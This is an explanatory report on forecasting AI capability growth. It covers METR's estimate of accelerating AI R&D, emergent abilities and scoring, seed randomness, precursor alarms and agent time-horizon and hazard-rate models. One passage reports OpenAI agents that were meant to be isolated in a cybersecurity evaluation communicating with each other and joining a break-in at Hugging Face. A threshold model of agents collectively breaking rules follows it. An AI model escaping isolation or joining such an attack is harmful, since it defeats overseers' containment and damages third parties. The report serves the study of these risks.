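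Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

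METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. With the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

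The period METR used for comparison may also exaggerate the change. It began nine months before o1's release, so it mixes the slower progress of the early models with the faster progress of reasoning models. Part of the 1.9 could be a delayed effect of the change in trend that Epoch AI found. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one reason its estimate could be too high.

The choice of models matters too. Looking only at the models Anthropic has released, one could argue that there was a single jump with its Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this explanation no longer works once the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.)

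All of this concerns well-specified tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. A benchmark can overstate the level of ability and still correctly show that progress has sped up, so this gap doesn't refute METR's estimate. But it is a reason not to assume that twice as much progress on benchmarks means twice as much in practical work.

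### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling the researchers

A twofold speed-up may sound as if each researcher has become twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the speed-up of researchers must be much larger. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She starts from effective compute, whose growth is the sum of two rates:

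g(total) = g(compute) + g(algorithms).

If compute and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimates, the total is one order of magnitude a year. To double that total while compute grows as before, algorithms have to contribute one and a half orders of magnitude, three times their earlier rate. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

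Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery is proportional to √(L × K), where L is labour and K is compute for experiments. With K unchanged, discovering algorithms twice as fast takes 4 times the labour, and three times as fast takes 9. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest about 12.

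The answer depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for three-quarters and experiments for a quarter, tripling the pace would take only 3^(4/3), or about 4.3, times the labour. Cotra also means that each researcher works ten times faster, not that Anthropic has ten times as many researchers. Ten people rarely do ten times the work of one, for much the same reasons that 10,000 agents don't work 10,000 times as fast.

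The amount of code researchers write is an even weaker measure of overall progress. METR (2026) showed in July how an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic could mean that researchers were only about 2.75 times as productive, because they also have to think, plan and interpret results. In Cotra's model with equal weights, algorithms would then improve √2.75, or about 1.7, times as fast, and overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

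OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) makes a similar point about the company's own staff. They were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind these measures because research has many possible bottlenecks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were also uneven, completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

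### When one dimension moves the others

Adding up the contributions of separate dimensions works if engineers can treat the change in each as an independent input. The efficiency of training algorithms stops being independent once AI helps to find better algorithms, because next year's gain in efficiency then depends on this year's AI capability, which is itself a result of the sum.

To see what this does, imagine that researchers without AI help would add 10 points a year to an index. Now suppose that every point gained raises the pace by 5% of its original value:

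pace = 10 × (1 + 0.05P),

where P is the number of points gained so far. For simplicity, the pace changes only at the start of each year.

| Year | Total without feedback | Points added that year with feedback | Total with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 40 | 33.75 | 81.25 |

In the first year, the two cases look identical. By the fourth, the total with feedback is about twice the total without it, although nobody has discovered a new kind of technique.

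Feedback also makes credit hard to divide. Suppose that 4 of the first year's 10 points came from a longer context window. An engineer who removed the longer window at the end of that year would measure a loss of 4 points. But if no one had ever built it, research would have been slower in every later year, and the total after four years would have been 67.75 instead of 81.25, a difference of 13.5 points. The accounts would list 9.5 of those points under better algorithms or whatever else the faster research produced. Both figures are correct, but only the larger one includes the window's effect on later research, and an analyst who used both would count some points twice.

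Small errors in estimating the strength of the feedback also grow over time. If each point raises the pace by 6% instead of 5%, the total is about 93 instead of 81 after four years, and about 1,816 instead of 1,133 after ten.

Such a curve doesn't have to continue. If each new discovery also became 5% harder for every point gained, the two effects would cancel and progress would return to 10 points a year. People who disagree about runaway acceleration largely disagree about which effect is stronger. Cotra thinks the feedback could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

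People had thought of this cause, but it is easy to list in the wrong form. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research had missed the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A list that records research only as "automated" or "not automated" gives no warning while people still run the laboratory and AI makes them several times faster. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

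If METR is right, even forecasters who treated the feedback as a matter of degree underestimated it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had built the feedback into a mathematical model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than three months before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of that model gave less than a 4% chance that progress would be at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to imply an AI-driven speed-up of just that size.

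## Abilities that appear abruptly as models grow

An analyst can watch feedback speed up progress, but an ability that smaller models lack entirely is harder to foresee. Developers have repeatedly made models larger in regular steps, seen overall error fall just as regularly, and then found that the latest model could suddenly do something its predecessors couldn't. An analyst could therefore measure every cause of improvement accurately and still fail to predict the next ability.

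### A smooth loss and a sudden skill

In its initial training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. The *loss* measures how badly it does this. For a single token,

loss = −ln p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly as developers add compute. Such curves had held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

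Wei and colleagues collected abilities that did not improve smoothly as models grew. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it from the small models' scores. Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, and LaMDA's at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

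Some techniques also help only above a certain scale. Prompting LaMDA to reason step by step improved results only in versions trained with at least about 10²³ operations. Davidson and colleagues estimated that on some tests this technique helped as much as increasing training compute about ninefold, but it would not have helped a small model.

One case in the collection shows how easily people can name the wrong cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training compute.

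The model size at which an ability first appears can also change. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion weights or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Other researchers soon got similar training to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warn against treating this size as a fixed property of the ability.

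### How a strict score turns a slope into a cliff

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their argument starts from the smooth loss. Suppose that a model with N weights has a loss per token of

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so that the loss shrinks as the model grows. The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which also changes smoothly. But a test of addition usually gives a point only if every digit is right. If the answer has L tokens and mistakes are independent,

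accuracy ≈ p^L.

For an answer of 20 tokens, the result is as follows.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the start, but the last column alone shows a model that can't do the task and then a larger one that usually can. The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't really, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

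Small tests exaggerate how abruptly abilities appear. A model that gets 1% of answers right has a 60% chance of scoring zero on a test with 50 questions, so a weak ability can look absent. Large gaps between the model sizes tested have the same effect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts that models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights scored 1%, 8% and 80% on three-digit addition. The largest model is more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so these figures can't show how steeply accuracy rose between them.

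Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly as the models grew. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they scored whole answers but used many more questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent on these tasks appeared under just two scoring rules. The first gives a point only for an exact match, and the second only if the model rates the correct option highest. Under the second rule, a model choosing between two options goes from no points to full points when it raises its probability for the correct one from 0.45 to 0.55. The *Brier score*, which in this case is the squared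 difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

Researchers could also produce such jumps deliberately. A family of image models improved steadily at recognising single handwritten characters as they grew, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several in a row right.

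Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, he and his two colleagues say more cautiously that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they state that they are not claiming language models can't have emergent abilities.

### What the reply leaves standing

The derivation shows that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change inside the model. But people who use a model, or worry about it, often care about the strict score. For example, a payment to a 20-digit account number goes astray if one digit is wrong. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, noting that the measure that matters most in practice or for policy may itself be discontinuous.

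Forecasters also have to predict where the rise will come, and the formula magnifies small errors in predicted per-token accuracy. If a forecaster expects the next model to get 97% of tokens right and it gets 95%, the predicted accuracy on a 20-token answer is 54% and the actual accuracy is 36%. Longer answers make this worse. At 100 tokens, 97% per token gives an accuracy of about 5%, and 99% gives about 37%.

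When a model becomes useful also depends on the user. A model that is right 1% of the time is useless to someone who needs a correct answer on the first try, but it can be useful to someone who can run many attempts and check each one. That second user can benefit from the ability while the benchmark score still looks flat.

Strict scoring explains many of the jumps, but some still appear under continuous measures. Snell and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and still saw a flat stretch followed by a rise. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same pattern for MMLU and the Chinese exam C-Eval, using both that probability and the Brier score. Performance stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, and then improved.

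### The same recipe with different luck

Large training runs are so expensive that a chart of ability against size usually has only one model at each size. Each model depends partly on its *random seed*, a number that sets things like its starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many models that differed only in their seeds to see how much the seed matters.

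In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks adding the longer numbers well and others failing. The share of successful networks grew gradually with size.

A gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a training run has a 10% chance of learning some skill at the smallest model size, and chances of 40%, 60% and 90% at the next three. The typical result changes from failure at the second size to success at the third, although the chance rises by only 20 percentage points. A developer who trains one model of each size will probably see an abrupt jump, but luck largely determines whether it comes at the second, third or fourth size.

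The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the loss, so strict scoring did not cause the split. They also found that no network below a certain size succeeded. The first successes appeared suddenly at that size, well before most runs succeeded. A few lucky successes among small models could therefore give forecasters an early warning that a typical larger model will have the skill.

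Training 80 large language models from scratch would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, and randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then retrained 80 copies on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others reached at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with the same mixture. The skill that some copies acquired and others didn't was mostly answering with one of the listed choices, so the experiment provides little evidence about how models acquire knowledge or reasoning.

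Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites a finding that changing just one of a network's starting weights by about 0.0000000001 can affect the outcome of training as much as replacing all of them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what happens inside a model when an ability appears. They used Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, and compared ten models trained from different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The models that learned it did so at widely varying points in training, though larger ones learned it earlier on average. Within a single run, the probability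 of the right token stayed tiny, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

The rise coincided with a change in the model's *attention heads*, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into a copy of the model from just before it, which gave the older copy most of the ability. This is good evidence that something in the network changes abruptly, at least for skills as narrow as predicting one particular token.

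### How often scores follow a curve

A benchmark usually tests many narrow skills, so its overall score could be predictable even if chance determines when each skill appears. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of various sizes. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores improved along a smooth, predictable curve as the training loss fell.

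Only some of the other 28 tasks showed sudden breakthroughs. On some, models with a lower loss scored worse, and on others, scores rose and then fell, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Results also depended on the details of the test. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in things such as the number of possible answers. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better. A curve that fits one laboratory's results may therefore not predict another's.

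Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). They predicted benchmark scores directly from the training budget. Earlier researchers had often predicted the loss first and then the score from the loss, which lets errors build up. The Apple team found that the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular benchmarks, for models of up to 17 billion weights. The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues has the same form. If accuracy is e^(−L × loss), then −ln(accuracy) is L times the loss, and the loss follows a power law.

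These findings don't necessarily conflict. The power law held for a fixed ratio of training text to model size, and scores on popular benchmarks may change more regularly than scores on a varied set of 46 tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from the research so far that choosing the metric carefully reduces the irregularities but doesn't remove them. It also reports that models with the same training loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. Developers normally change their data between generations, so they can rarely rely on this.

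### Making small models show what large ones will do

Extending a curve helps little if every existing model still scores at chance, because the scores show no trend. Snell and colleagues got information out of such models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual. The more examples they used, the weaker a model could be and still show the ability.

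They described a model's score as

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B,

where B is the score from guessing, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which the ability appears. While the loss is above E, the score stays at B. Fine-tuning on D examples shifts E according to

E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C,

where k, a and C are numbers fitted to the results. To predict when a model will manage the task without fine-tuning, the researchers extended this formula down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt.

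They tested it on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. Using only saved copies of the 3-billion-weight model, all of which performed at or near chance, they predicted when the 7- and 13-billion-weight models would succeed. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. They then discarded the more advanced copies to see how early the method would still work.

| Benchmark | How much more compute the first successful model had used |
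|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a factor of 4.3 would give about eleven months' warning, and a factor of 1.9 about five. Better algorithms or new kinds of training in the meantime would shorten the warning. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecast of one of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of the compute. Smaller models had already begun to succeed at the task in that forecast.

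On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16%. The researchers predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would begin to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they couldn't check this because Meta had released none that large. They suspect the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills, because fine-tuning on one task may not teach the combination.

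### Watching for a precursor

A developer with access to a model's internal workings may be able to watch an ability take shape during training. Researchers understand this process best for *induction*, the skill of continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Marta Kowalska" has appeared once and the model reads "Marta" again, it uses induction to predict "Kowalska".

Two kinds of attention head work together to do this. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "Kowalska" carries the record "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, an induction head locates the token with that record and copies "Kowalska". Induction heads need these records, so previous-token heads develop earlier. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study of 34 models. In that study, every model with more than one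 layer abruptly became better at using its context after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the previous-token head to predict when networks would acquire induction. Howe trained 30 small networks on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds, and they acquired induction between training steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning signal was the previous-token score passing a fixed level, which typically happened 975 steps before induction appeared. Howe used half of the networks to set the width of the forecast interval at about 300 steps, and induction appeared within the interval in all 15 of the others.

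The training loss predicted the order in which the networks would change just as accurately, but typically only 50 steps in advance, when the change was already under way.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance and applied it to new networks. It was right for 10 out of 10 in a wider design and 9 out of 10 in a different artificial language. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, the gap between the alarm and induction more than doubled. A proportional rule worked better:

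time of emergence ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm.

If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range of 5,550 to 6,800. The new rule was right for all five networks in a further test at a learning rate Howe had not used before.

To test for false alarms, Howe built networks that could not learn induction, either because they had only one layer or because their training text contained no repetition. The alarm did not go off for any of these networks in the original language, but it went off for all 10 such networks in a language where previous-token heads were useful for another purpose. Combining the alarm with a measure of the model's behaviour removed these false alarms.

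These were two-layer networks that Howe could train on a single graphics card, and the language-model tests covered only one ability. Howe says the method is not yet ready for leading models. Most abilities that worry people have no known precursor, and a company that trains one very large model has no set of similar runs to calibrate an alarm on.

### Someone has to name the ability

All of these forecasts require someone to choose an ability to look for first. Fitting a curve requires a benchmark, the fine-tuning method requires examples of the task, and Howe's alarm requires a known mechanism. Howe also tried a more general statistical signal that needed no task labels, in networks learning arithmetic or handwritten digits. It initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a confirmation test and turned out to have been responding mostly to changes Howe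 had made to the training.

Developers can partly make up for this by testing many abilities. BIG-Bench contained dozens of tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance, and Wei and colleagues considered these prime candidates for future emergence. Testing new models on a broad set of tasks that current models fail can reveal a new ability soon after it appears, even if nobody predicted when it would. But Wei and colleagues add that people probably don't know all the tasks a language model can already do from a prompt.

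Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how unpredictable leaps in capability are. One of the main evidence gaps they list is that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will have particular capabilities. They advise governments to watch for qualitatively new capabilities as well as the overall pace of progress. Some of the disagreement may arise because people have different predictions in mind. Forecasting the next model's loss is fairly routine, and forecasting its score on a familiar benchmark sometimes works, but nobody has shown how to forecast an ability for which there is no test.

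### When the group changes and the agents don't

Scientists in other fields use "emergence" for something broader than a jump in a score. Krakauer and colleagues argue that it requires a new and simpler description of a system, one that predicts its behaviour without tracking every part. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden. Birds that avoid crowding their neighbours, match their direction and stay near them form a flock that steers around obstacles as a unit, although no bird directs it.

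Groups of AI agents can also do things that tests of a single agent would not reveal. According to METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 communicated with one another and took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Sociologists use *threshold models* to explain how crowds can change their behaviour abruptly, and the same mathematics applies to agents. Suppose each agent in a group of identical agents has a 0.2% chance of breaking a certain rule on its own initiative. Each can also see what the others do, and will join in once five others have broken the rule. The chance that at least five start independently, and so set off the rest, depends heavily on the size of the group.

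| Number of agents | Expected number that start on their own | Chance that the whole group joins in |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 2 | About 5% |
| 5,000 | 10 | About 97% |

A developer who tested the agents one at a time would measure the same 0.2% in every case. Even a trial with 100 agents together would almost certainly look safe.

Real agents are unlikely to have such a neat threshold, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once. To find out whether contact between agents causes a group's behavior, an experimenter has to run the same agents on the same task with and without a way to communicate, using groups of different sizes. Engineers can name and control both the number of agents and their means of communication, but the effects of the two don't simply add up. In the example, if 5,000 agents couldn't see one another, about ten would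 break the rule and the rest would carry on as before.

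## Staying on course over long tasks

Even a small chance of error per step adds up when an agent takes thousands of steps, just as a 0.2% chance of breaking a rule adds up across 5,000 agents. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step but struggled to string many steps together. At the time, they couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. If METR was right, agents could suddenly finish much longer jobs by making slightly fewer mistakes.

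### How METR measures a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks of very different lengths. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and greatly speeding up a program that tests trades on past data takes 8 hours. The other seven are machine learning research projects, which METR rates at 8 hours each.

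METR timed more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. It scored each attempt by an agent as a success or a failure, so an agent that did most of a job usually got no credit. It then read each agent's horizon off the S-shaped curve described in the first section.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

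The time these tasks take humans is a good guide to how hard they are for AI. The correlation between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate had a strength of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But Fithian points out that METR found a low correlation when it tried the method on video understanding, and that other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon may therefore not mean much for some kinds of work.

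### A constant chance of failing

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A long task consists of many steps, and an agent can fail at any of them. Suppose that an agent that has not yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute's worth of work. Statisticians call this chance the *hazard rate*. The agent's chance of completing the whole task is then

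P(t) = 2^(−t/T),

where t is the time the task takes a person and T is the agent's 50% time horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so T is the agent's half-life, measured in human working time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks completes 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate q:

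t = T × log₂(1/q).

The logarithm is 0.32 for 80%, so the 80% horizon is about a third of T. It is 0.0145 for 99%, so the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of T. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

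People who need high reliability therefore have to wait much longer. The 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is about three and a half years if horizons double every seven months, or about 22 months if they double every 3.6 months.

The same reasoning works with steps instead of minutes. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, half of its runs will have failed by step 69, because 0.99^69 is about 0.5. If the chance is 0.1%, half will have failed by step 693. On a 300-step task, the first agent succeeds 5% of the time and the second 74%. A small gain in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, looks like a new ability, just as a small gain does when a long answer is scored strictly.

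Agents can also improve by correcting their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at a share m of its steps and catches a share c of those mistakes in time, its chance of failing at each step is

m × (1 − c).

If m is 1%, an agent that catches 90% of its mistakes has a 0.1% chance of failing per step. If it learns to catch 99%, the chance falls to 0.01% and its half-life grows tenfold, to about 6,930 steps, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

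### Evidence for and against a constant rate

Some of the best support for a constant rate comes from experiments that controlled the number of steps. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* analysed 10,664 runs and tested whether the decline in success best fitted a constant chance of failure per step, a straight line or a sudden threshold. The constant chance fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly. Strong models were almost perfect up to a certain length and then began to fail, so tests on shorter tasks alone would have given no warning.

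METR's more varied tasks fit a constant rate less well. Gus Hamilton reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, which can be written as

P(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^κ).

If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant, which gives Ord's formula. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports Hamilton's estimates of κ as 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. The difference matters most for people who need high reliability.

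| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a task four times as long as T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 0.32 T | T / 69 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.28 T | T / 110 | 9% |
| 0.6 | 0.15 T | T / 1,160 | 20% |

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted Hamilton's analysis and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Agents do better than the original formula predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

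*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't establish that an agent becomes steadier once it has got into a task, because the tasks also differ in other ways. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 4 hours on half of all tasks and 15 minutes on the other half, with a constant hazard rate on each kind. Averaged over all tasks, its success rate is 45% at one hour, 36% at two hours, 30% at three and 25% at four. It fails in 55% of runs in the first hour, but in only 16% of the remaining runs in the fourth. The hazard rate seems to fall because nearly all the runs that last that long are on tasks with the 4-hour half-life.

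Repeated runs suggest that such differences are large. Fithian calculated that an agent's runs on the same task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time if each run were an independent draw at the success rate METR's curve predicts. The actual figure was 83%. As with GPT-5 on tasks of about two hours, success depends heavily on the particular task and less on luck. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. For example, it would not help an agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half.

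### When one mistake leads to another

Ord's original formula doesn't account for what happened earlier in a run. But an agent's mistakes stay in its context window or notes, where they can mislead it later. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the agent kept repeating an action that hadn't worked, such as a command that returned an error. In the memory experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote false general rules in its notes and then failed at puzzles it had previously solved.

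Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a job, and the job fails if the agent makes two mistakes. The agent completes 98% of 20-step jobs and 74% of 100-step jobs. Now suppose the first mistake confuses the agent and raises the chance of another to 5% per step. Its success rate falls from 98% to 93% on the short jobs and from 74% to 46% on the long ones. A developer who tested the agent only on short jobs would barely notice the problem.

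If mistakes build up like this, the hazard rate rises during a task and κ should be above 1. Hamilton's estimates are below 1, but mistakes could still be building up within each task, because differences between tasks lower κ when it is estimated across them. To separate the buildup of mistakes from differences between tasks, researchers need to know when each run went wrong as well as whether it succeeded.

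### A work week on checkable tasks

In November 2026, METR reported that horizons had reached about a work week and were doubling every 3.6 months. Signs of this faster pace had appeared in 2025, when Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days, or about 3.4 months, using only models from 2024. However, they thought this period was too short to be a good basis for extrapolation.

Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of the November update that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that timing people on very long tasks is slow and expensive. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The results for the best models also became very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's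 12-hour horizon.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

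All of this concerns tasks with a clear right answer, but METR's update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models produced no useful evaluation designs and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier that month, METR (2026) had described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

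Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this weakness in 2025. They listed 16 features that make work "messy", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or the need to coordinate with others in real time, and counted how many each task had. The average was 3.2 and no task had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that pattern held, a task with 12 features would have a success rate about 70 points lower than the average METR task, but nobody had tested whether it continues that far.

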